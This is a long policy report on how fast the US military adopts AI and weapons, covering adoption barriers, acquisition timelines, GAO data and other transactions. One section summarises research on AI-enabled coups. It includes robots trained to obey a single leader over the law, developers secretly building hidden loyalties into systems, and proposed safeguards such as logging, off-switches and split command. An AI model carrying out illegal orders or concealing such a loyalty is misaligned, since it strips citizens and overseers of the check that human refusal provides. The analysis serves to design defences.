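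Testing can take years even when a program starts quickly. In 2011 the Navy received an urgent request for an uncrewed helicopter that could watch an area and help find targets. It awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, which first flew in 2013. The Navy did not have clearance to use it in operations until 2019, after six more years of development and testing. Accidents in 2020 then grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft. Engineers were changing the Fire Scout throughout those six years, so testing alone does not account for the delay. The later accidents make it hard to argue that the Navy should have tested less. Steckler wants more testing capacity and criticizes DoD for cutting its central testing office in 2025.

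Integration means fitting a new tool into a unit's existing habits, tactics and training. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement off Yemen, the captain of a warship put off installing an available AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The captain did not have enough doctrine or training to judge whether the software would help. The story comes from one unnamed defense official, so it shows only that such a delay can happen, but it is the case that applies most directly to software.

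Human oversight slows the use of a weapon after a unit has adopted it. Someone has to approve the mission, clear the airspace and, in most cases, authorize a strike. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The difference came mostly from the rules of engagement, which leaders can change. Steckler would keep human authority over the use of force even where it takes longer, because he thinks letting machines decide would make conflict more likely.

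### What a major war would change

Steckler expects all eight barriers to be substantial in peacetime, or even in a limited war. A total war with a country as strong as China would weaken most of them.

| Barrier | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|
| Political | Among the first to fall, as budgets pass quickly and opposition to military AI fades |
| Bureaucratic | Faster procedures and more willingness to take risks |
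| Cultural | Resistance at first, then rapid change once the consequences are plain |
| Testing | Much quicker, though equipment must still meet a minimum of safety |
| Technical | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Industrial | Higher output, but continued shortages of parts the country cannot make |
| Integration | Still slow, because units must learn new ways to fight |
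| Oversight | Some faster approvals, but people still authorize force |

Past wars give some support to the argument that militaries integrate new systems slowly. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, a country fighting for survival. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. Limited wars have done even less to speed up integration. Mine-resistant vehicles reached Iraq quickly once Gates took up their cause, but only after years of urgent requests, and Steckler writes that the earlier delays led to hundreds of deaths. He concludes that the United States cannot count on adapting after a war begins, and should build, test and train with its new systems beforehand.

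His forecast is troubling for the time buffer. If he is right, what he calls political obstacles would be among the first things to give way in a major war, while a shortage of batteries would last much longer. Those obstacles include congressional committees that ask how DoD will spend its money and citizens who object to autonomous weapons, and these are some of the ways legislatures and the public respond to a new capability.

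### Evidence that adoption can be fast

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, and Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. A soldier told Steckler that when a drone fails, "we simply stop using it". That makes sense for cheap drones with human pilots, because a failure usually does little harm and the unit has others. It would make less sense for an expensive autonomous aircraft, or for one that might mistake friendly troops for the enemy.

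The United States has fielded one weapon quickly without facing a threat to its existence like the one that removed barriers in Ukraine. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a contract worth only $30 million for a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. Its designers had copied a working Iranian drone, which let them skip much of the invention. Nobody yet knows how many drones the company can make.

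Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI is already spreading faster than earlier military technologies did. The military spent years on limited trials of laser-guided bombs, but some AI tools have gone from research to combat in months. Official programs account for only part of this. Units try out new software in exercises. In Ukraine, troops use a system called Delta to combine information from drones, satellites and other sensors, and developers update it within days while it is in use. Soldiers also adopt commercial tools without asking permission, as they did with civilian GPS receivers in the 1990s. Purchasing rules do not slow this "shadow" use, and outsiders are unlikely to hear of it.

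In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that theories of slow diffusion do not fit armed forces, and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception. Doctors have good reason to wait because they may be sued if they rely on a faulty AI tool, but a military that fears a rival has good reason to hurry, and taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear most of the consequences of its mistakes. Secrecy also makes those mistakes harder to find. DoD's January 2026 AI strategy adds to the pressure by ordering a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Sullivan writes that AI tools allowed Israeli forces in Gaza to go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

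These examples are strong evidence that militaries can put AI to use quickly, but weaker evidence that AI transforms them. Steckler accepts that Maven has sped up American strikes on Iran but thinks it has not fundamentally changed how the United States fights. A force can find targets much faster and still use the same aircraft, units and strategy.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a tool arrives before anyone has worked out how to use it. In Steckler's cases, units tend not to use it. Kreps agrees that doctrine and training lag, but in her cases people use the tool anyway. India, for example, deployed an AI air-defense network in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. Both happen, and it matters which is more common, since even an error-prone targeting program can frighten the people who live where it is used.

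### Software and better models

Steckler concedes that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale than drones. They need no motors or launch crews, they are cheaper to test, and nonlethal tools require fewer approvals. But they depend on data centers and computing power, which Ukraine is finding scarce as it uses AI for more of its targeting and coordination. Language models also produce false information, so commanders hesitate to trust them with important decisions.

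Advances in AI during 2026 weaken some of the technical barriers Steckler describes more than others. His evidence that progress in object detection has leveled off concerns the older, specialized models that drones usually carry. Newer models that combine images with language could understand a scene better, but they need more computing power than a small drone can supply, and a drone whose link is jammed cannot rely on a data center. Larger aircraft have room for better computers and sensors, and Steckler himself thinks capable autonomy is close for an uncrewed jet that flies alongside fighters. Better models should also help prepare data. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project complained that the service's data was scattered and unlabeled, and AI can increasingly sort such data.

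The biggest gains should therefore come where computers are large and connections are reliable, which is more likely in a headquarters or an intelligence office than on a battlefield. A government office that wants to watch its own population would also have these conditions. It would face little jamming, would not need to manufacture thousands of drones, and might already hold the photographs and records its software required. The remaining obstacles would mostly be people with the power to refuse, and a government can weaken that power by changing the rules. The argument for slow adoption is therefore much less reassuring about surveillance software than about drones.

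## The case that slow adoption limits the abuse of force

Many of the people who can refuse an abusive order are soldiers and minor officials. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs people to find its leaders, arrest them and guard the prison. Any of these people may refuse, or agree and then stall. Writers who see a benefit in slow adoption worry that AI will take over these jobs before governments have found another way to check such abuses.

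### Why coercion has needed so many people

The fullest statement of this worry is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators need other people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going. They think mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation may matter as much as the loyalty, since an officer who thinks the rest of the army won't join a coup has good reason not to join one either.

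AI that could do these people's work would weaken the check. A leader has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but developers decide in training whose orders a machine will follow. In one of the scenarios, a country in a standoff with a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but in the rush nobody settles which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them.

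If people's ability to refuse orders protects the public only while they do the military's work, faster adoption of AI shortens that protection. It could end well before the armed forces are fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. The kind of work that AI takes over therefore matters more than how much AI the military buys. A program that summarizes intelligence reports leaves every soldier in place, but a few thousand armed robots that answer to one general could replace the battalions a coup needs.

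Davidson and colleagues described AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. Such systems could outperform top experts at planning and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers altogether. They noted that many researchers thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. Robot soldiers may arrive later than software of similar ability, because they would face the same practical obstacles as drones.

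Slow military adoption would help prevent only some kinds of coup. It would help against a leader who controls the military's robots, a developer who has secretly trained them to obey someone else, or a hacker who seizes them, because all three depend on the military already having the robots. In another scenario, a company chief or senior official has sole access to the most powerful AI and uses it to design and build weapons in secret. DoD's ordinary purchasing rules would do little to slow that person down.

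### Abuses that need no robots

Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses more on abuses short of a coup. Cheap data processing could let a government watch far more people and prosecute far more of its political enemies. The slowness of a large bureaucracy has also limited what leaders can do, and AI could remove much of that delay.

Suppose a tax office has enough staff to examine 1,000 people closely each year. A government that wanted to punish 50,000 donors to the opposition would need 50 years. With AI reading the records, the government might need only a few weeks, and many of the cases could be legally sound, because some of the donors will have made mistakes on their forms. The abuse would lie in the choice of targets, so an official who handled a small share of the files might never see an order that looked unlawful. For this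 reason, human refusal has always been a weaker check on selective prosecution than on shooting at a crowd. The shortage of staff has limited selective prosecution more, and AI could end that shortage without replacing any soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions, where a head of state could replace independent-minded staff with loyal software. Outsiders may not notice such changes quickly. According to Forethought, government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how officials use their products, much of the work is secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to examine it.

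### Who refused in Seoul

Forethought's example of the human check is South Korea, where commanders' refusals during a constitutional crisis "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly could end it by majority vote, so his government tried to stop lawmakers from voting. About 1,900 police closed off the building, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows. At 01:02, with soldiers inside the building, 190 of the 300 members voted to lift martial law, 39 more than needed.

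*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several officers who helped make the vote possible. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, delayed the helicopters for 40 minutes by refusing them entry three times because the people asking would not clearly explain the flight's purpose. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of the legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. When the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police (translation from Asiae's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*).

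The most senior commanders mostly obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between 9 and 18 years in prison for their parts in an insurrection, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). One was Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces. Three days after the martial law declaration, he had said that he sent troops to the Assembly but defied an order to drag lawmakers out, Bloomberg reported in *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The judges reduced his sentence because he had helped investigators, but they found that he had played the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to block the vote. They also gave another general some credit for sending his troops unarmed, according to a Korean court report, *Martial Law Commanders All Sentenced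 to Prison* (Choi, 2026). The judges attributed the lack of direct force to reluctant field officers and soldiers, and to the citizens who resisted them.

The national police chief also did some of what Yoon wanted. Won credits him with ignoring an order to arrest lawmakers, but he had already sent officers to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him a year later for sending them, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

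Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became the best-known refuser for telling his troops not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly, and the defense ministry decorated him. Investigators have since found evidence that he first passed on the order. Yu (2026), in *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief*, reports that he told units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles, take batons and remove people from the building. He reversed these instructions at around 1 a.m. If that timing is right, the reversal came within minutes of the vote and probably did more to prevent a clash with the crowd than to let the vote happen.

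Prosecutors indicted Cho in August 2026. According to Asiae's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, his lawyers argue that he thought the deployment was an unannounced drill and deliberately kept his men at the bridge, and an earlier special prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or even a refusal. *Hong Jang-won and Cho Sung-hyun Sent to Trial for Insurrection* (Jeong, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged Hong Jang-won, the deputy intelligence chief who had exposed the plan to arrest politicians, on the same day as Cho. Neither case has reached a verdict.

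Partial obedience was therefore common that night, with several officers following their first order and balking at the next. Some of those who refused outright were mid-ranking and could point to a specific rule. There were also other reasons for the failure. fnnews (2026) reported that the court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 thought his plan imprecise and found that he had tried to keep physical force to a minimum. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that an appeals court will rule on his case on that date.

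Even so, the episode is good evidence for a modest version of the argument. Yoon's plan needed thousands of people to cooperate within about two and a half hours, and a small number who were slow or unwilling seriously disrupted it.

With AI, officials who are asked to find people may lose their power to refuse long before soldiers who are asked to seize them do. The head of counterintelligence had planned to arrest 14 prominent people and asked Hong to locate them. The police chief received a similar list. By Won's account, neither Hong nor the police chief cooperated. Software with access to phone records and street cameras might have found most of the 14 in minutes, and the head of counterintelligence would not have needed to ask anyone outside his own command. It would still have taken soldiers to carry lawmakers out of a barricaded chamber.

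### Delay, and the people who cause it

The army already had the helicopters it sent to Seoul, so slow procurement caused none of the delay. They arrived late because one colonel had the authority to keep them out and would not let them in without a reason. This case separates two claims that defenders of slow adoption often confuse: that delay itself protects people, and that the rules and officials that happen to cause delay protect them.

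If delay itself protects against the abuse of force, its cause does not matter, and a late budget protects as well as careful testing does. Either one keeps soldiers and officials in their jobs longer and gives lawmakers more time to act, though the extra time helps only if lawmakers use it. Delay also holds up safeguards. Forethought wants Congress and the courts to adopt AI faster so that they can keep up with the agencies they oversee, and making an auditor wait two years for software to examine those agencies does not add any protection.

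A long delay can also end abruptly. Davidson and colleagues expect wars and other emergencies to bring rushed deployments with little scrutiny. A military that bought almost no AI for ten years and then a lot during a month-long emergency could end up with weaker safeguards than one that had adopted it steadily and tested as it went.

Events in Seoul give more support to the second claim, which does not require anything to be slow. A lawyer who answers in an hour can stop an illegal order as well as one who takes a month, and a month would be too late to stop an order to seize a parliament. The claim also offers a way to judge each acquisition reform separately. Shortening the imaginary Air Force drone's wait for production money would weaken public protection only a little if Congress still decided on the purchase, but much more if an executive could buy the drone without asking Congress.

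Delay still has some value, because good rules take time to write. Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which they fear could happen quickly. But both they and Forethought, in a later post, ask governments to write the rules now, and neither proposes slower procurement as the remedy.

### Rules that could replace refusal

One proposal, law-following AI, would have developers train government systems to refuse illegal orders. Today's military AI just follows instructions, and its operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. Supporters of the proposal have not settled which laws should count, or how a machine should judge whether an action would break them. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. A robot sent to South Korea's National Assembly would have had minutes to judge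 whether President Yoon's declaration of martial law was legal, a question that took the Constitutional Court four months to decide.

Some of the South Korean officers relied on rules narrower than a general duty to defend the constitution. Colonel Kim asked what the flights were for. Colonel Yoon pointed out that investigators must specify a suspected crime before they seize evidence. Developers could train and test a machine on narrow rules like these more easily than on the general duty, but such rules are also easier to get around. The special forces, for example, could have invented a purpose for the flight.

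A second group of rules would limit the force one person commands. Davidson and colleagues suggest that small groups of autonomous weapons could each report to a different junior officer, so that a general would still need the cooperation of many people. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act only after several people approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it. Davidson and colleagues also want the military to buy from several independent developers, in case one has built a hidden loyalty into its systems, and to give each weapon an off-switch that does not depend on its AI.

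South Korea shows how a rule about approvals could fail. Yoon needed his defense minister and several top commanders to cooperate, and they did. He had earlier moved a defense minister who opposed martial law to another post and appointed one who favored it. Requiring several signatures achieves little if the leader chooses everyone who signs. Colonel Kim and the military lawyers could get in the way partly because they were too junior for a president to have picked them. Requiring approval from many junior officers therefore looks safer than requiring it from a committee of generals, although it is also slower in battle.

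Forethought's main oversight proposal is to log all government use of AI, keep the logs as federal records, and have software flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI systems create records as they work, which makes them easier to audit than people in some ways. Logs seem best suited to detecting selective prosecution, because a reviewer with 50,000 files can see a pattern that no single official could. They would be less useful against a coup completed overnight, unless the warning reached someone who could act on it in time.

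The two publications differ on who should enforce such rules. Davidson and colleagues thought contracts between AI companies and governments especially promising, because a government cannot change the terms by itself. The later post expresses more doubt about contracts, because a company that retains no data cannot easily tell what its customer is doing. It favors legislation. DoD could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time, but Congress has to pass a defense authorization bill every year and can attach rules to it. The post also predicted more interest in oversight if the president's opponents took control of Congress, and they won both houses in November 2026.

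A leader bent on seizing power could still remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they think many such leaders would be opportunists who act only when seizing power is easy. Safeguards could stop these leaders even if they would not stop more determined ones.

### Obedient officials and foreign armies

The argument from refusal can make past bureaucracies sound gentler than they were. Won points out that the worst atrocities have often been decided at the top and carried out by people lower down. In 1980, when South Korea was under martial law, soldiers killed large numbers of civilians while suppressing an uprising in Gwangju. When martial law was next declared, in 2024, soldiers from the same army did not fire at the crowd. Both operations relied on human soldiers, so something else must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is the country's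 decades as a democracy.

A machine trained to obey the law might have refused in 1980, when most of the soldiers did not, because it would have had no career to protect and no court-martial to fear. Replacing soldiers with such machines could therefore strengthen the check on a government, if the rules were good and the government could not secretly rewrite them. These conditions are hard to meet, but a government that meets them has less reason to delay adoption.

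Slower adoption could also leave Taiwan or the United States unable to resist a Chinese threat, in which case it would limit the US government's power to coerce people but increase China's. Forethought accepts that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption and treats this as a serious drawback: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." It prefers safeguards that do little to reduce military capability. Davidson and colleagues make a similar concession about productivity, and add that burdensome rules are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

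Some safeguards would barely hinder the military in a foreign war. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. The ban would not apply to foreign invaders, and it would not delay drone deliveries to the Pacific. Surveillance software is harder to restrict in this way, because an agency can use the same program to search foreign and domestic records.

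## How long major weapons take, and whether reform has shortened it

A major American weapon takes 12 years to reach its first users, and arguments about slow acquisition often begin with that figure. It comes from GAO, which published its twenty-fourth annual assessment of DoD's costliest weapons in July 2026. The assessment covers 104 programs, on which DoD expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, 23 use the middle tier of acquisition, and six are future weapons not yet on a pathway. GAO left out classified programs, although they account for a substantial share of the services' spending.

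GAO counts the months from a program's start to its initial operational capability. For most programs, it counts from the start of full-scale development, which leaves out earlier research. For a few, it counts from an earlier point, when engineers are still working on the underlying technology. If a program began in the middle tier and later moved to the full process, GAO counts from the start of the middle-tier work.

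| Major programs | Number | Average time from start to first capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already in use | 43 | 132 months (11 years) |
| Still under way, with a public date | 17 | 149 months expected (over 12 years) |
| No date reported, or a classified one | 15 | Unknown |

GAO's overall average of just over 12 years seems to cover only the programs still under way. The average for all 60 programs with public dates is about 137 months, or a little over 11 years.

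The estimate of 149 months will probably rise. It leaves out six programs that have not yet set a new date, most of them because of long delays. If those six took 15 years each, the average for all 23 would be about 157 months, or 13 years. Other programs have kept their official dates even though earlier steps have slipped. Over the past year, eight programs postponed events such as operational testing or the decision to begin full production. The Navy has moved the date for its Columbia-class submarine back by only six months, although it expects the first boat to be at least 18 months late.

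Comparing one year's average with the next can also mislead, because the list of programs changes. If a missile that took six years leaves the list and a submarine that takes 15 joins it, the average goes up even though no program has slowed down.

### Programs that never delivered

An average delivery time also leaves out programs that deliver nothing. The Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was supposed to replace the ground system that controls GPS satellites. The Space Force ended the program in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion, because it doubted OCX could deliver enough in time. According to GAO, satellites already in orbit cannot use some of their most advanced features.

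The Navy planned to buy 20 Constellation-class frigates and committed more than $3.4 billion to six of them before it had finished the basic design. In November 2025 it cut the program to two ships, and this spring it was still reviewing whether those would be useful. It now plans a different frigate, its third attempt at a small warship. The Army spent more than seven years on the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun for supporting infantry, before canceling it. The Army said it wanted to stop buying obsolete or ineffective equipment, while GAO blames prolonged development problems. Both explanations may be right, since long delays can make a vehicle obsolete before it is delivered.

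In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2016) pointed out that cancellations make the system look faster, because many canceled programs would have taken longer than average to finish. Timing each new attempt separately also understates how long users wait. The Army began trying to replace its Kiowa scout helicopter in 1985 and was still trying when Tate wrote, 31 years later, though no single program took that long.

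The same thing is happening with the Army's augmented-reality headset, which overlays information on soldiers' view of the battlefield. After eight years and three efforts, the Army has nearly 10,000 headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs, and most will go into storage. The Army is about to begin a new program with its own start date.

Canceling a failing program can still be the right decision. GAO complains that DoD "fails slow", whereas successful companies review each product at least every six months and stop the bad ones before spending much on them. But average delivery time is a poor target for reformers, because DoD could lower it by canceling the slowest programs, without delivering any weapons sooner.

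### Have programs become slower?

Two statistical studies found little sign that the typical program has slowed down over the decades, although reformers often say that acquisition has. Tate examined about 100 programs and parts of programs that reached first use from the late 1980s onward. The median time was about eight years throughout, with no upward trend for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or space systems. The programs on which DoD spent the most did take longer over time, and Tate suspected that these highly visible cases had led people to think acquisition was slowing in general.

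*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) uses data on more than 200 programs begun since 1963. Among finished programs, the starting year explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long they took. The p-value was 0.86, so if there were no real trend, chance alone would produce one at least this strong 86 percent of the time. The average duration, including unfinished programs at least five years old, was 6.9 years.

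Dwyer's 6.9 years and GAO's 12 were measured differently, so the gap between them does not show that programs have slowed by five years since 2020. Dwyer counted upgrades and variants separately, and these usually take less time than new designs. She also measured from either the start of full development or the later decision to begin production, whereas GAO sometimes measures from before development. A list of current programs also tends to overrepresent slow ones, because a program that takes 15 years stays on the list longer than one that takes three.

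Dwyer's result could miss a recent slowdown because it is based on finished programs. Of the programs that began in 2012, for example, the quick ones had finished by 2020, but many of the slow ones had not. Dwyer did find that unfinished programs begun before fiscal 2015 were expected to take longer than finished ones had, and she thought that DoD might have more very slow programs than it used to. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the typical program did not slow down much between the 1980s and the 2010s, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown since then. Even if programs take no longer than before, they can still be too slow if commercial technology improves faster than it used to.

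Programs run late partly because their first schedules are unrealistic. Tate compared each program's first schedule with the average for its type. If fighters usually took eight years and a new one was scheduled to take six, he counted its schedule as 25 percent optimistic. Programs with more optimistic schedules ran later, and on average they overran by more than the amount their schedules had been optimistic. Some of these schedules were set without a real estimate. The Army gave one planned combat vehicle a delivery date before anyone had chosen a design concept.

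Tate thought much of the rest came from complexity. He cited a study of space probes that found more complicated missions took longer to develop, and that nearly all the failures were missions NASA had tried to build faster than their complexity allowed. Software has similar limits, because programmers discover new work as they go and adding people to a late project makes it later. The research on software dates from the 1970s, so AI that writes code may loosen these limits, but better paperwork cannot remove them.

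### Does less oversight save time?

Many reforms have tried to speed up programs by reducing oversight by the defense secretary's office. In one sample of 24 programs, staff needed two years on average to complete the steps for a single major oversight review. *Cycle Times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform*, a brief by Dwyer and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, tested whether programs moved faster under weaker central oversight. It sorted six decades of reform into eight periods, according to whether the defense secretary's office was tightening its control or handing decisions to the services.

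Programs that began under looser control took 15.6 months longer on average, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that central reviews are a main cause of delay. This does not prove that oversight speeds programs up, because the periods also differed in technology, budgets and the kinds of weapons DoD was buying. Engineers may keep working while other staff prepare for a review, and a skeptical reviewer may stop a service from starting with an impossible schedule. If so, removing a review would save less than the two years its paperwork takes.

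The brief expressed doubt that the reforms of 2016 and 2017 would speed up major programs. Those reforms moved many decisions to the services and created the middle tier of acquisition, which has now run long enough to judge.

### The middle tier of acquisition

Whether a program can meet the middle tier's five-year limit depends heavily on how much of its technology already works. DoD rates technology readiness on a nine-level scale. At level 3, researchers have shown in a laboratory that an idea is sound. GAO treats most technologies as mature from level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions.

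Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered the middle-tier pathway with immature technologies, some of them at technology readiness level 3 or 4. Eleven programs started without identifying which new technologies they depended on. The Army identified those for its XM30 combat vehicle only this year, seven years after the program joined the pathway, and several were immature. DoD still considers the XM30 a five-year effort, partly because it counts from 2021, when it first committed money, and not from 2018, when it approved the program.

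Several programs have left the middle tier with nothing that troops could use. The Navy ended work on an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile early, without a usable weapon. The Air Force started its program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines in the middle tier, then moved it to the traditional process, where it expects to need another seven years. The first bombers with new engines should be ready 14 years after the program began, longer than the average major program takes.

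The F-15EX fighter did much better, reaching full production within five years. It is an updated version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, and all its critical technologies were at level 7 or above when it entered the pathway. Three other programs also entered the middle tier to field a system rather than develop a prototype, but none has fully moved into production.

The middle tier therefore seems to work for products that need little invention, as urgent purchasing did for mine-resistant vehicles. GAO wants DoD to admit only mature technologies to the middle tier or develop the immature ones separately, and DoD has agreed. The change should keep one unready sensor from delaying an otherwise finished aircraft. But it would also move some of the slowest work to before a program's time is counted, so the middle tier's record could improve a lot even if the total time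 from laboratory to squadron fell only slightly.

GAO's sample may also make the pathway look worse than it is. Most of the 23 current programs GAO reviewed are expensive enough to count as major programs, and smaller ones may be finishing on time.

A deadline can also put pressure on testing. The Air Force has cut the planned test flights for its hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, officials told GAO that the prototyping schedule has almost no margin left. If one flight fails badly, the program probably cannot complete all five by the deadline.

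### How much time late budgets cost

Acquisition officials often blame Congress for delays, because continuing resolutions stop them from starting programs or raising production. DoD has begun 37 of the past 49 fiscal years without a full budget, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026). In a GAO survey of 74 acquisition programs covering fiscal 2022 to 2024, officials from 36 programs said the resolutions had affected their schedules, and officials from 33 reported little or no effect of any kind. GAO did not choose the programs at random, so the shares may not hold for DoD as a whole.

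When a continuing resolution lasted more than three months, DoD committed 18 percent of the year's research and development money between January and March, compared with 29 percent in years with shorter resolutions. For procurement, the share was 14 percent, compared with 25 percent. DoD committed much of the money later in the year, when contracting offices were busiest.

DoD can ask Congress for exceptions to the limits of a continuing resolution, but it seldom gets them. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) found that the services drafted 87 acquisition requests for fiscal 2024. DoD sent 46 of them to the White House budget office, and Congress approved only one in its first continuing resolution. The Space Force had planned to buy ten satellite launches that year, but it could buy only three until the full budget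 passed in March.

A late budget can delay a program long after the money arrives. The Navy's new ocean surveillance ship, which listens for submarines, was due to receive its first funding in October 2017 but didn't get it until May 2018. The program then fell behind DoD's spending targets, which make no allowance for a late budget, so the Navy cut that year's funding from $12 million to $7 million. By March 2023 the ship was almost two years behind schedule, partly because of that first delay.

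Established programs have more protection because their research and procurement money stays available for several years. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon copes with funding hiccups* (2021) reported GAO's finding that this had limited delays to major programs. Program offices have learned to expect a late budget. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) described the practices DoD had adopted to manage late funding, and many officials now schedule contracts for the second or third quarter of the fiscal year. A survey may miss such delays, because an office that never planned to sign a contract in October would not report a March signing as late.

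The total delay caused by continuing resolutions is unknown because DoD does not track how they affect its programs. They clearly delay new and fast-growing programs, often by months and occasionally by longer. But they explain little of the 11 or 12 years a weapon takes, since programs already have funding for most of that time.

### The 2025 reforms and AI

None of these figures can show whether the 2025 reforms work. GAO took most of its schedule data for major programs from reports dated September 2025, two months before DoD published its new strategy. Even if the reforms halved development time, a major weapon begun in January 2026 would not reach its first users until about 2032. An earlier sign would be whether new middle-tier programs start with working technology, which GAO can check every year.

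Ships and missiles are also a poor guide to how long AI software takes, because software can be copied without a shipyard or a factory. But OCX was mostly software, and it was still unfinished after 13 years. Unlike a commercial AI model, it had to be written for a single customer with unusual needs. An AI system that DoD commissioned from scratch, with a long list of fixed requirements, could take as long.

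When military AI depends on a new vehicle, the military can't use it until the vehicle is ready. The Navy began its program for the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine, in 2017. The Navy received the first prototype in September 2025 and expects the other four in January 2027. If reform cut the average time for major weapons from 12 years to eight, autonomous submarines and aircraft might arrive years sooner, and Congress would have less time to set rules for them. The timing for commercial AI software would stay about the same.

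## What the Defense Innovation Unit and other transactions speed up

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which DoD opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, built its process around other transactions (OTs), which are exempt from the standard procurement rules. Officials who use OTs report saving months at the contracting stage. It is harder to say how much sooner troops get something they can use, because DoD keeps poor records of what happens after the prototype.

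### What the law allows

Congress first authorized other transactions in 1989, as a temporary power for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds DoD's most experimental research. It later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole department, and expanded it to cover prototypes and production. The U.S. Code section *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* covers projects that would directly improve military equipment or make personnel more effective. The heads of DARPA and DIU, the secretaries of the military departments, and anyone else the defense secretary designates may use this authority.

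According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model, or a commercial product put to a new military use. An AI model that a company already sells could therefore qualify as a prototype if the military tried it on a new task.

DoD must also meet one of four conditions:

- at least one nontraditional contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
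- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry pays a share of the cost;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A company legally counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has done no DoD work that falls fully under the government's cost accounting standards. The category is therefore not limited to start-ups, and both Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca qualify.

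Standard contracts include clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook. For an OT, the two sides negotiate all the terms from scratch. The company may not need a government-approved accounting system or certified data to justify its prices. Officials can show the company a draft and revise the terms with it, which they generally cannot do during a standard competition. Some OTs also let either side withdraw, whereas under a standard contract usually only the government can. An AI supplier that objected to how the military was using its software might therefore have a right to withdraw.

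The biggest time saving may come after the prototype. If DoD chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can give that company the production work without another competition, through either a production OT or a standard contract. Space Force officials working on software for missile-warning satellites told GAO that skipping the second competition mattered more to them than which type of contract followed.

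Since 2025, the administration and Congress have pushed DoD further in this direction. Hegseth made OTs the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway in March 2025, and Trump's executive order a month later told DoD to prefer them more generally. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act then widened a related power to award production work without a new competition. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, that power now covers all commercial products and services, no longer just "innovative" ones.

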